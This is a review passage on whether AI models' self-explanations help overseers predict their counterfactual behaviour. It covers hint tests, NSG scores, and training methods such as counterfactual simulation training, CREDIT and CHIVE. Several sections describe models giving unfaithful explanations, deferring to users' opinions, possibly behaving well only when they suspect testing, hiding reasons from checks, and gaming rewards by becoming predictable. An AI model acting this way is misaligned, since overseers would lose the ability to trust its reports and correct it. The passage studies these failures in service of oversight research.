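The denominator is the observers' error rate without the explanation, so NSG is the net share of errors that the explanation removes. For GPT-5.2, explanations raised accuracy from 72.50% to 82.05%, for an NSG of 9.55 / 27.50 ≈ 34.7%. An NSG of 1 would mean observers predict perfectly with the explanation, and a negative NSG means they do better without it.

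| Model explaining itself | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Gain in points | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 3.8 | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 69.3% | 76.7% | 7.4 | 24.2% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 10.3 | 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 10.8 | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 9.6 | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 7.4 | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 8.1 | 28.4% |

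Explanations helped observers predict all 18 models, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points and an NSG of 11% to 37%. Qwen 3 4B and Claude Opus 4.5 both gained 7.4 points, but Opus has the higher NSG because observers made fewer errors in predicting it without explanations. Larger Qwen models explained themselves better than smaller ones. Size made no consistent difference among the GPT, Claude and Gemini models, and a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters had the best score overall.

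Explanations cannot eliminate all of the remaining errors, because a model may answer the same question differently on another run. Mayne and colleagues sampled two models repeatedly to estimate the NSG of an observer who always predicted the model's most likely answer. It was 78% for Qwen 3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with measured values of 36% and 35%. Randomness therefore accounts for about a third of the shortfall from 100% for Qwen and about a seventh for Gemma.

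The observers were also biased toward predicting a change, which explanations partly corrected. When the model's answer stayed the same, they predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without the explanation and 12% to 20% with it. An overseer who runs this test should also measure how accurate it would be to always predict that the answer will stay the same. If observers with the explanation aren't more accurate than that, they have learned little from it.

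The two most accurate observers improved by about 5 points, while the other three improved by 11 or 12. The difference remains after normalizing, with an NSG of about 23% for the better observers and 33% to 36% for the rest. All five were modest models even when the study came out, so explanations may add less for an overseer who uses a current frontier model as the observer.

### Explanations borrowed from other models

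Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations helped predict its behavior more than another model's did. When they replaced each model's explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer, NSG fell in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. For the GPT-5 family, it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%.

In one case, it mattered which model wrote the explanation. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman in her thirties would soon leave her employer. In their explanations, GPT-5.2 put most weight on her short time at the company, and Sonnet on her low pay and junior job given her age and degree. The input was then changed to give her a postgraduate degree and three to five years at the company. GPT-5.2 switched to predicting that she would stay, while Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five observers predicted each model's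 new answer correctly from that model's explanation and incorrectly from the other's.

The averages are less striking than that case. Across the five families, borrowed explanations delivered 88% to 95% of the benefit, even though whoever wrote them knew nothing about the model except its answer. Mayne and colleagues attribute the remainder to privileged access, meaning information that a model has about itself and outsiders lack, but other researchers have tested for this and not found it. The more practical result for an overseer is that observers mostly learned from these explanations how language models in general would judge such a case.

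### Explanations that mislead every observer

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. The rate was 15% for the smallest Qwen model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, the lowest rate they list. Because the definition doesn't require the observers to have been right beforehand, some of these explanations may have failed to correct a mistake rather than caused one.

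GPT-5.2 gave a highly misleading explanation in one of the traffic dilemmas. A self-driving car's brakes have failed. The car can continue into a concrete barrier and kill the four men inside, who include two doctors and an executive, or swerve and kill four women with the same occupations who are crossing on a red light. GPT-5.2 chose the barrier. It explained that keeping to the current path is generally better than swerving into people, and that a car shouldn't deliberately hit pedestrians even if they are crossing illegally.

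The principle of inaction doesn't mention gender, so a reader would expect the same choice with four women in the car and four men on the crossing. Instead, GPT-5.2 swerved. Claude Opus 4.5 also cited a principle of inaction in the original dilemma and dropped it when the genders were swapped. Both models made the choice that killed the men in both versions. Each model answered each version only once, so chance may have played a part. But the stated principle didn't determine the choice, and an overseer couldn't have learned this from the explanation alone.

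In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a never-married white woman who worked as a manager earned more than $50,000, citing her occupation as the main reason. It predicted that an otherwise identical woman who was black and divorced did not. Its explanation for the first prediction had mentioned neither race nor marital status. The pair shows that the explanation left out something that affected the prediction, but because both features changed, it doesn't show which one mattered.

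On average, though, the misleading explanations didn't cluster around protected characteristics. In the income task, a change in education made a highly misleading explanation roughly one and a half times as likely, while changes in race, sex or age made no difference. The type of task mattered more: NSG averaged 43% across all models for diabetes and 6% for the traffic dilemmas. For Gemma 3 12B it was −30% on the dilemmas, so the observers would have predicted its answers better without its explanations. An overseer can't assume that a good score on medical questions carries over to moral ones.

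The model's stated confidence helps somewhat in deciding which explanations to trust. When Claude Opus 4.5 reported high confidence in its answer, its explanation improved the observers' accuracy by 16.8 points, compared with 8.9 at medium confidence and 2.9 at low. Explanations from the GPT and Gemini models also helped more at high confidence than at medium, but smaller open models showed no consistent pattern.

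### People as observers

Human overseers may not learn as much from an explanation as a language model does. Hong and Roth (2026) gave the two-step test to both in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* Twenty-eight people predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, first without its explanation and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

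The study scored 100 predictions for each of seven kinds of follow-up question, so the 2-point gain in accuracy was 14 more correct answers out of 700. If the predictions were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.6 points, which is larger than the gain. Participants became much more confident in their predictions but not measurably more accurate.

Language models gained far more from explanations, about 15 points for a stronger judge and 31 for a weaker one. These figures may overstate how much the explanations helped, because the judges could decline to guess when they thought the answer didn't follow, and an explanation that encouraged them to guess more often would raise their score. On the questions that people also answered, the judge and the people made the same prediction only about 60% of the time. Chen and colleagues had found GPT-4 a good substitute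 for human annotators, but their annotators only had to say what an explanation implied. An overseer should be wary of using a model observer's score to estimate what people would learn.

The participants' notes suggest why explanations helped so little. Participants did well when an explanation stated a criterion they could apply directly to the new question, but sometimes a plausible detail misled them. One person noted that the explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and inferred that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth use this note to illustrate how a persuasive explanation can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

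*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) tested counterfactual explanations on 236 people who worked with an AI that estimated Dutch house prices. One group saw no explanations, and another saw scores for the importance of each feature. A third saw single counterfactuals, such as how much smaller a house would have to be for the estimate to drop by €50,000. A fourth saw counterfactuals that gave a range of values.

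When participants then predicted the AI's estimates for 20 new houses, no group did significantly better than the group without explanations. They later chose, for each house, whether to rely on the AI or on themselves. Those who had seen ranges relied on the AI significantly more often than the group without explanations, provided they could see all the details of the house.

Relying on the AI may have been sensible, since participants tended to make larger errors on their own. But an overseer has to notice when the AI is wrong, and someone who defers to it more without predicting it better is less likely to catch its errors. The study design may also have limited what participants could learn, because Röber and colleagues treated postcode, energy efficiency and monument status as immutable, as a recourse tool would, so no counterfactual could show how the AI used them.

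They also report that only 7% of papers proposing counterfactual methods test them on users. In the earlier user studies they review, people consistently said counterfactuals helped them, but tests of their understanding gave mixed results. However, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of loan decisions, found that counterfactuals lowered people's reported understanding of the information they were shown.

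People's satisfaction with an explanation also doesn't show whether it helps them predict the model. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) analysed ratings by 206 people and found that satisfaction depended most on whether the suggested change was feasible and whether people trusted it to work. These qualities matter to an applicant, so a developer who chose explanations for auditors by user satisfaction would again be favouring explanations suited to recourse.

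### Which form of explanation helps most

Feature attribution methods, such as SHAP, are a common alternative to a model's own explanation. They score how much each part of the input influenced the answer. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) turned these scores into sentences to compare them with explanations the models had written. They used GPT-5-mini as the observer and 1,204 pairs of questions, with both questions in a pair about the same encyclopedia passage. The table gives the percentage-point gain in how often the observer predicted the model's exact answer.

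| Explanation shown to the observer | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence, quoted in a template | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attribution result reworded by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word, quoted in a template | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

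Influential words were useless without their context, and rewording the evidence to make it more fluent removed most of its value. An auditor who gets attributions should therefore ask for the original sentences rather than a polished summary.

Step-by-step reasoning about one question on a passage often contains facts that answer another, and these help an observer predict any competent reader of the passage, not only the model that wrote the reasoning. Llama's reasoning raised accuracy by 24.0 points when GPT-5-mini predicted Llama and by an average of 18.2 points when GPT-5-mini predicted the other two models, so about three quarters of the benefit was not specific to Llama.

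Mayne and colleagues found that, for the Qwen 3 models, the explanations written for users predicted behaviour better than the reasoning traces, which were five times as long. Chen and colleagues saw no clear difference between the two. When the task is to judge a person, an observer may need only a short list of the factors that counted, and a long trace may make those factors hard to find.

### How the test inputs shape the score

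An explanation's score depends on which changed inputs are used to test the observer's predictions of the model's output. Whoever chooses those inputs has to decide how close to the original, how realistic and how varied they should be, so the recourse criteria apply here too.

If the changed inputs are too close to the original, an explanation can't improve an observer's predictions. Suppose every changed application differs from our applicant's by at most $1,000 of income, and the bank rejects them all. An observer who predicts "reject" each time is always right without an explanation, and NSG becomes zero divided by zero. Hong and Roth's follow-up questions came close to this case because they only replaced a word such as "all" with "some". People correctly predicted 82% of GPT-4's answers to these questions without explanations, and explanations added 2 points.

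If the new inputs are too far from the original, the test measures something other than the explanation's faithfulness. Mayne and colleagues take an example from the earlier work, in which a model's explanation is that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. The observer must then predict the model's answer to whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The observer can tell from the explanation that the model compares weights, but also needs to know what weight the model would assign to a dollar bill, so a wrong prediction wouldn't show that the explanation was unfaithful.

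Unrealistic inputs cause a different problem. When Mayne and colleagues applied the concept-editing method of Matton and colleagues to cancer records, it produced a record of a patient in her thirties who had reached menopause at 40 or later. An observer could not predict from any explanation of the original case how a model would handle that contradiction. To avoid such cases, Mayne and colleagues took their counterfactuals from real records.

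But real records also limit what the test can detect. Suppose, as before, that nobody from postcode A has ever applied to the bank with an income below $80,000. Among applicants who owe $10,000, the explanation "I approve anyone who earns at least $62,500" would predict every real decision correctly, although it omits the postcode. Only an unusual application, such as one from postcode A with an income of $55,000, would expose the omission. Mayne and colleagues also list an edited record of an executive on a very low salary as inconsistent, but an auditor might want that record to find out whether a model responds to seniority or to pay.

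The test inputs should also be varied, because a set of very similar ones can miss whole parts of the model's behaviour. Even in a varied set, an average over thousands of ordinary pairs can hide a failure on the few an overseer cares about most. A regulator concerned about discrimination should score the pairs that change race or gender separately, and add more if real records contain too few. A developer choosing a model for a hospital would want test inputs that resemble the hospital's patients. No single NSG can serve both, so anyone who reports one should also say how they chose the inputs.

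### Predictable models that misjudge their own boundary

These results seem to conflict with the 2025 experiments in which models asked for a minimal counterfactual usually gave one that did not reverse their decision. If models can't identify where their decisions change, it is surprising that their explanations help anyone predict those decisions.

The loan example shows how both can be true. Suppose a language model follows the toy formula, but when asked for the smallest change that would get an applicant like ours approved, it always gives an income of $55,000. The true threshold is $62,500, so the answer is always wrong and its validity is zero. An observer who takes $55,000 as the threshold and predicts the model's decisions for incomes spread evenly from $0 to $200,000 will be wrong only between $55,000 and $62,500. That is 7.5 / 200, or about 4% of cases, so the observer's accuracy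 is about 96%.

Mayne and colleagues also avoided fine distinctions in the 2026 study by sorting ages, working hours and other numbers into broad groups before they built the pairs. An explanation therefore only had to convey which features counted and in which direction, yet observers who had read it still mispredicted 18% to 30% of the answers. The models in the 2026 study were also more recent, which may account for part of the difference between the studies' results. The two studies suggest that a model's explanation is a rough guide to its decisions, and that an overseer who needs an exact threshold should search for it by running the model.

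The evidence from open-ended tasks is less favourable. Karvonen and colleagues showed observers a conversation in which a model had done something unexpected, and asked them whether a particular edit to the prompt would change that behaviour. None of the five observers, which ranged from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, predicted better when given explanations from Qwen models that hadn't been specially trained to explain themselves.

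Two differences probably explain much of this. In the datasets that Mayne and colleagues used, each case has about ten labelled features, and a model explaining itself can say which ones mattered. In an open conversation, the cause can be something nobody would think to mention, like the parameter names that led Gemma to misdescribe a program. The questions about open conversations were also harder, because even the edits that had no effect were ones the investigating model had considered promising. An overseer of AI agents faces cases more like these conversations than like the tidy records in Mayne and colleagues' study.

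### Prediction without a description of the computation

An explanation can let an overseer predict a model's decisions perfectly and still misdescribe how the model works. Suppose the bank's model also contained an instruction to reject every applicant from 2030 onwards. An overseer given only the scoring formula could predict every decision until then. The overseer could find the instruction by testing applications with later dates, but would have no reason to run that test.

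An explanation can also be faithful without helping anyone predict the model. Chen and colleagues point out that a model's weights, the numbers that define its computation, are a perfectly faithful explanation, but no person could use them to predict anything. The borrowed explanations provided about nine tenths of the benefit without any access to the computation, which suggests that prediction depends little on knowing it. Karvonen and colleagues explicitly define an explanation as a claim about behaviour that experiments can test, not an account of the model's internal computation or of the training that produced the behaviour.

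Karvonen and colleagues tried three tools that read a model's internal activations, and none improved the observers' predictions. The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature that the edit targeted and the behaviour, but it hardly ever connected them. When a language model checked one tool's output, it found an explicit statement that the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

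This may not matter much for decisions that an overseer can rerun. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run the model could test the edit instead of predicting its effect. They see such tests as a way to measure how reliable explanations are before relying on them for questions that no experiment can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it silently suspected it was being tested. The explanations "I refused because the request was harmful" and "I refused because I thought someone was watching" can predict the same refusals in every test the overseer can run.

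Success on ordinary cases is even weaker evidence if a model has an incentive to mislead. The models in the study by Mayne and colleagues had no clear incentive to misreport how they judged patients and employees, and the paper does not establish how its results relate to models that do. A model with an incentive to hide a reason could give explanations that predict its decisions accurately in the cases it identifies as likely to be checked.

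## Training models to predict their own counterfactual behaviour

Language models first learn to predict text, and then to give answers that people or automatic checks approve. Neither stage compares what a model says it would do with what it does in another conversation. Suppose a model that follows the toy formula explains that an income of $60,000 would have been enough, when the formula still gives a rejection at that income. A rater may approve the explanation because it is clear and sensible. Unless the rater also tests the model with an income of $60,000, training rewards it for a false statement about itself.

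As this would suggest, models without special training are bad at predicting their own counterfactual behaviour. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen3-8B how its answers to exam questions would change if a hint were removed from the prompt. The model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, although the researchers had picked the questions so that about half of the answers changed. When Karvonen and colleagues asked the same model a similar question in different words, it predicted a change at least 99% of the time, whether or not the hint had affected its answer.

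### The hint test

Both studies used versions of the hint test. A researcher adds a cue to a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and records the model's answer, then asks again without the cue in a new conversation. If the answer changes, it depended on the cue, and a faithful explanation should mention the cue.

A 2023 paper by Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman made the test well known. According to *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026), that paper drew wide attention to models whose written reasoning interpreted evidence selectively to reach a conclusion that seemed settled in advance.

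A model can fail the test in two ways. Suppose a language model follows the toy formula but also subtracts 0.5 from the score if the file contains a note that the branch manager has doubts. It rejects our applicant with or without the note, so it would be wrong to give the note as the reason. Another applicant scores 0.3 without the note and −0.2 with it, so the model would be wrong to leave out the note when explaining her rejection.

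*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) reports both errors in recent models. Of the eleven frontier models tested, nine credited a user's suggestion in only 1% to 31% of the cases where it had changed the answer. GPT-5 mini credited the suggestion in 71% of those cases, but also in 65% of the cases where the answer would have been the same without it.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the model

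Hase and Potts turn counterfactual simulatability from a test into a training method. In counterfactual simulation training, the observer is a second language model, called the simulator, and the explanation is the reasoning that the first model writes before it answers. The method has five steps:

1. Make pairs of inputs. In one version, the original question contains a planted cue and the changed question does not. In the other, a language model writes a related question, for example by turning "most" into "least".
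2. Run the model on both questions and record its answers.
3. Show the simulator the original question, the model's reasoning and answer, and the changed question. The reasoning passes if the simulator correctly predicts the model's answer to the changed question.
4. Have the model rewrite any reasoning that fails, up to ten times, until the simulator predicts correctly.
5. Train the model to make the passing reasoning more likely and the failing reasoning less likely, then repeat from step 2.

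The condition in step 3 is

g(x, r, y, x′) = f(x′)

Here g is the simulator's prediction, r is the reasoning, y is the original answer, and f(x′) is the answer the model actually gave to the changed question x′. The formula contains no term for how small or realistic the change is, or how convincing the reasoning sounds. Comparison with a second simulator, which is given the answer but not the reasoning, shows how much the reasoning contributes to successful predictions. Training gives more weight to reasoning that improved the prediction.

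Before training, the simulator caught 12% of the cases in which a planted cue changed gpt-oss-120b's answer on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. After training, it caught 87%, with false alarms in fewer than 3% of the other cases. Across four datasets, a score that combines detection with avoiding false alarms rose by 31 to 48 points. Instructions alone helped less, and they had also given mixed results in the earlier work on rationale-guided prompting. For Qwen3-235B, training gave a score 25 points higher than the best prompt did.

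In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat the last doughnut, which her husband had said he was saving, and adds that she thinks it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed with her, and its reasoning mentioned her opinion but didn't disclose that it had influenced the answer. After training, the model wrote in its reasoning that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate and that it would adjust its answer to fit her view, then agreed with her again. The answer still follows her opinion, but an overseer can now see this by reading the reasoning.

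On the general questions, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, the simulator that saw no reasoning also improved, so the gain came from more predictable answers rather than better reasoning. Training on planted cues did not carry over to general questions, or vice versa. Cue training also barely carried over to cues that argue against an answer, such as a note marking an option as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, the combined score rose from 34% to 72% on cues in favour of an answer but only from 53% to 57% on cues against one.

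An overseer who sees only a model's final answer needs that answer to acknowledge any suggestion that influenced it. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with an older method that adds acknowledgements to the reasoning. Judged by its reasoning, the model then told influential suggestions from irrelevant ones fairly well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.74. Its final answers scored 0.50, which is no better than guessing.

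The researchers' own method, CREDIT, has the model state what it relied on in the last line of each answer. They then sample four answers without the supplied information. If at most one matches the answer that the information supports, they label the information influential, and if at least three match, they label it irrelevant. They correct the last line to match the label, leave the rest of the response unchanged, and train the model on the corrected responses. Balanced accuracy in the final answer rose from 0.49 to 0.86.

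### How CHIVE finds causes that nobody planted

In a hint test, the researcher plants the likely cause and so knows what it is. Causes that nobody planted are less obvious. Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time and cited the show's popularity in its reasoning. When the researchers moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

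They found this with their CHIVE system, which works in four steps:

1. **Sample.** The target model answers tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations, 30 times each.
2. **Screen.** An investigator model looks for unexpected behaviour that appears in at least 30% of the responses to a prompt. It then fixes a yes-or-no question that decides whether any single response shows the behaviour.
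3. **Investigate.** The investigator edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses, and has another model answer the fixed question for each. It repeats this with other edits to test rival explanations.
4. **Verify.** A judge model scores how well the experiments support the investigator's conclusion, and the evaluation keeps only cases that score at least 8 out of 10.

Each investigation yields up to four claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. Karvonen and colleagues count a claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, count it as false if the change was at most 15, and discard it if the change fell in between. The table applies these thresholds to the program whose random-number function Gemma-3-27B described incorrectly.

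| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the error | Shift in points | Claim that the edit matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 of 30 | | |
| Rename "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" | 1 of 30 | 83 | True |
| Rename them to "range" and "offset" | 6 of 30 | 67 | True |
| Rename them to "upper" and "lower" | 17 of 30 | 30 | Discarded |
| Add a comment on what the parameters do | 22 of 30 | 13 | False |
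| Show the function without the rest of the program | 28 of 30 | 7 | False |

The pattern supports the investigator's conclusion that names suggesting upper and lower limits misled Gemma. But "false" here means only that the edit had no large measured effect. The 95% interval for the added comment runs from a rise in errors of about 7 points to a fall of about 33, so the comment may have helped somewhat. Because the two thresholds are far apart, chance alone is unlikely to change a claim's label from false to true. The training data use 10 responses per version instead of 30, so their labels are noisier.

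Recourse methods discard changed inputs that don't alter the decision, but CHIVE keeps them because a model can't learn which edits matter without also seeing edits that don't. A complete investigation costs about $1 to $2 in investigator-model fees.

Karvonen and colleagues first used the claims to test the three activation-reading tools described earlier. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation with Gemma and estimated the probability that each claim was true. Its AUROC, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, was 0.814 without tools and between 0.808 and 0.812 with them. Gemini 3.1 Pro did markedly worse with two of the tools.

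In one case, Gemma had looked up a Twitch channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from a default setting of an unrelated function. A tool's output suggested that Gemma's activations represented famous streamers, so Opus wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference. The same kinds of tools had helped auditors find quirks that researchers had deliberately trained into models. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such quirks appear in the activations as concepts unrelated to the prompt, whereas something in the prompt usually causes ordinary behaviour.

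### Yes-or-no predictions and written explanations

The claims also served as training data. Karvonen and colleagues showed a model one of its own conversations, asked whether a particular edit would change its behaviour, and trained it to answer yes or no in line with the measured result. They did this with Qwen3-8B, using investigations by Claude Opus, and with Qwen3.5-397B, which investigated itself and so could not have improved by copying a stronger investigator.

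Both models improved on new conversations, including simulated safety tests unlike most of the training data. They also improved on the hint test, which they had not been trained on. Each cell in the table shows how often the model said that removing the hint would change its answer, first when that was true and then when it was false. A perfect score is 100 / 0.

| Model and hint | Before training | After training | Claude Opus 4.8 as an outside observer |
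|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 100 / 100 | 82 / 9 | 67 / 12 |
| Qwen3-8B, cue in an exam question | 99 / 99 | 83 / 53 | 75 / 10 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 0 / 0 | 11 / 0 | 32 / 3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, cue in an exam question | 19 / 1 | 45 / 1 | 62 / 3 |

Before training, the smaller model said yes to almost everything. It learned to discriminate, though it still gave many false alarms on exam questions. The larger model remained too reluctant to say yes. Its AUROC improved more than these percentages suggest, so an overseer who could read its probabilities might get better results by lowering the threshold for "yes".

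A yes-or-no prediction only helps an overseer who already has an edit in mind. A written explanation could point to a cause the overseer hadn't considered, so Karvonen and colleagues also trained the models to reproduce the investigator's reports, which list causes and the experiments that support them. On the hint test, the larger model's accuracy at citing the hint only when it mattered rose from 59% to 68%, while the smaller model didn't improve. On new conversations, the trained models' explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific counterfactuals that were often wrong.

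The difference in training targets may explain this. Each yes-or-no answer came from a measurement, but the reports also contained the investigator's interpretation, which could be wrong. A model that imitates reports can also learn to write "renaming the parameters cuts the error to 3%" without learning when such a sentence is true. This explanation is an inference, and Karvonen and colleagues offer others, including that strong observers already predict well from the conversation alone. When a case had one clear trigger, the trained models named it more often, but the researchers treat that result as preliminary because the same pipeline produced both the training data and the test.

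### Do models know something that outsiders don't?

A model might predict itself well by learning general facts about its behaviour, which any observer could learn from the same examples, or by drawing on privileged access to its own internal state. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) devised the standard test in *Looking Inward*. They train a model on examples of its own behaviour, train a second model on the same examples, and compare how well each predicts the first model's behaviour on new inputs. If the first model predicts itself better than the second does, that is evidence of privileged access.

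| Study and target model | What the models had to predict | Self-trained | Cross-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues, Llama 70B | A property of a short answer, such as its second letter | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| Binder and colleagues, Llama 70B | Whether a hint or a challenge would sway the answer | 74.5% | 76.5% |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Whether and how the answer changes without a hint | 83.4% | 58.1% |
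| Karvonen and colleagues, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B | Whether an edit changes behaviour in an open conversation | No advantage | No disadvantage |

The disagreement between the last two rows is puzzling because both studies used the same pair of models. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that varied conversations require more training data. If the second explanation is right, a model must learn how it generally behaves before it can benefit from any private information.

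Binder and colleagues suspect that a model predicts its own behaviour by internally simulating its answer and then identifying the property it was asked about. This would explain why their models could not predict features of long responses, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. It could also explain Li and colleagues' result, where the answer was a single letter. But it doesn't explain why Binder and colleagues found no advantage in predicting the effect of hints.

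In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answers would change if a cue were missing, using labels measured on the model before training. Its ordinary answers drifted somewhat during training, despite a penalty for changing them, so some of the labels went out of date. The model never saw labels for its new behaviour. Yet when the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, its explanation fitted the new behaviour 79% of the time for hints in exam questions, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals.

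As a control, Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the original model to explain the drifted one. This copy was right 78.5% of the time on the exam questions, against about 88% for the drifted model explaining itself, so the new behaviour had not simply become easier to explain. Without the penalty, explanations instead fitted the old behaviour better.

When Guo and colleagues deliberately corrupted the labels, the effect appeared if at least 70% of them matched the model's current behaviour, but not at 60% or below. However, the effect still appeared when they trained on labels from a Llama model, which matched Qwen's only 53% of the time. They call their account of when the effect appears incomplete.

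Critics doubt how much such results show about introspection. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that one model may predict itself better than another does simply because the two differ in training or in how they generalize. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels derived from their own activations, and found that simple classifiers could predict the labels equally well from the input alone. They accept that simulating one's own answer would count as privileged access, but not as introspection in the stronger sense of representing one's own internal states. However, *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own behaviour without explicit training for it. Mayne and colleagues found that self-explanations had a small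 advantage over borrowed ones, which also suggests privileged access.

An overseer can use an accurate prediction whether or not it comes from introspection. If an outside model predicts equally well, the overseer may prefer it, because its predictions are less likely to be biased in favour of the model under audit. A model's privileged access to its own workings would matter most when the cause of a decision is not visible in the conversation. The experiments in the table don't cover that case. They test predictions of what a model would answer to a given prompt, or of whether a change to the prompt would alter its behaviour.

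### What different rewards would teach

The best evidence on which reward to choose is about whether the labels need to be true. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same statements about what it had relied on, but shuffled them between examples. The model learned the format but did no better than guessing. Guo and colleagues found a similar result with corrupted labels. These studies did not reward models for small, realistic or persuasive counterfactuals, so the claims below about those rewards are inferred from how they would score an answer.

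Suppose a developer rewards the loan model for proposing a small change, using a score of 1 minus Gower's distance. For our applicant, an income of $41,000 scores 0.998 and the true threshold of $62,500 scores 0.963, so the false answer gets the higher reward. The model would learn to propose tiny changes without learning anything about where its decision switches.

If the developer tests each proposal and scores invalid ones 0, the ranking reverses. The score for $41,000 falls to 0, while an unhelpful $200,000 still gets 0.733. A model that is unsure of its threshold would then score better on average by overshooting slightly. If it gave $62,500 a 50% chance of working and $70,000 a 90% chance, its expected scores would be 0.48 and 0.86. Overshooting is a better error than falling short because an overseer can shrink a change that is too large. Proximity is therefore useful as a secondary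 reward, once a test has confirmed validity.

Rewarding a model for realistic counterfactuals would teach it which traits tend to occur together among applicants. The model could receive the full reward for changing a renter with a low income into a homeowner with a high one, even if it ignores home ownership when it decides. It would also learn to avoid unusual combinations, including those that reveal a fault.

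Rewarding persuasiveness seems worst for oversight, because the model would learn which reasons people expect. Raters expect a bank to consider income and debt, so an explanation that cited them would score well even if the decision had depended on postcode. The nearest evidence is Chen and colleagues' finding, described earlier, that people's ratings of an explanation were almost unrelated to how well it predicted the model's behaviour. Training on those ratings would therefore do little to make explanations accurate, and might teach the model to hide reasons that sound bad.

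A model rewarded for measured outcomes can also score well by changing its decisions to make them easier to predict. For example, a loan model that rejected everyone would be perfectly predictable. A milder version of this seems to have happened on the two datasets where Hase and Potts's model gave more predictable answers without better reasoning. The penalty that Guo and colleagues used limits such changes. Karvonen and colleagues tried a similar penalty, which left the model's ordinary behaviour almost unchanged but did not improve its predictions.

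Developers should also train on varied edits. When Zhou and colleagues trained a model only on users' suggestions, it became worse at recognizing the influence of other sources, such as retrieved documents. Training on four kinds of information improved its recognition of all four, and some of the improvement carried over to new kinds. About half the edits should change the decision, or the model can score well by always giving the more common answer.

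### When to run the edit instead of asking

If an overseer can run the edited input, doing so is almost always better than asking the model what would happen, because it gives the actual answer and a single edit takes little compute to test. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their prediction tasks have no practical use.

Asking the model is useful when there are too many decisions to rerun. Suppose a company has 10,000 responses and a user's opinion changed 500 of them. At the rates measured for the trained Qwen3-8B on opinions, the model would flag 410 of the 500 and 855 of the other 9,500. The company could rerun 1,265 cases without the opinion instead of 10,000, though it would miss 90 of the changed responses. At the model's rates for exam questions, 5,450 cases would be flagged, so the company would avoid far fewer reruns. The company would first have to measure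 these rates on its own data by rerunning a random sample that includes unflagged cases.

An overseer may also not know which edit to try. A model's explanation can suggest one, but so can an outsider. Karvonen and colleagues took four unusual behaviours whose causes researchers had found with an interpretability tool. They described only the behaviour to two Claude models and asked for likely causes. For every behaviour, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Deciding which guess was right was harder, and an overseer should do that by running the experiment.

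Nobody can rerun some cases, such as a decision by a retired model or one that may have depended on an unspoken suspicion of being tested. A trained self-report may be one of the few sources of evidence in these cases, but its accuracy on planted hints is a poor guide to its accuracy here. Hase and Potts found no transfer even between planted cues and ordinary related questions. Li and colleagues warn that overseers may rely too heavily on self-reports as the reports improve. Guo and colleagues leave open whether the reports would stay faithful in a model that had learned to deceive.
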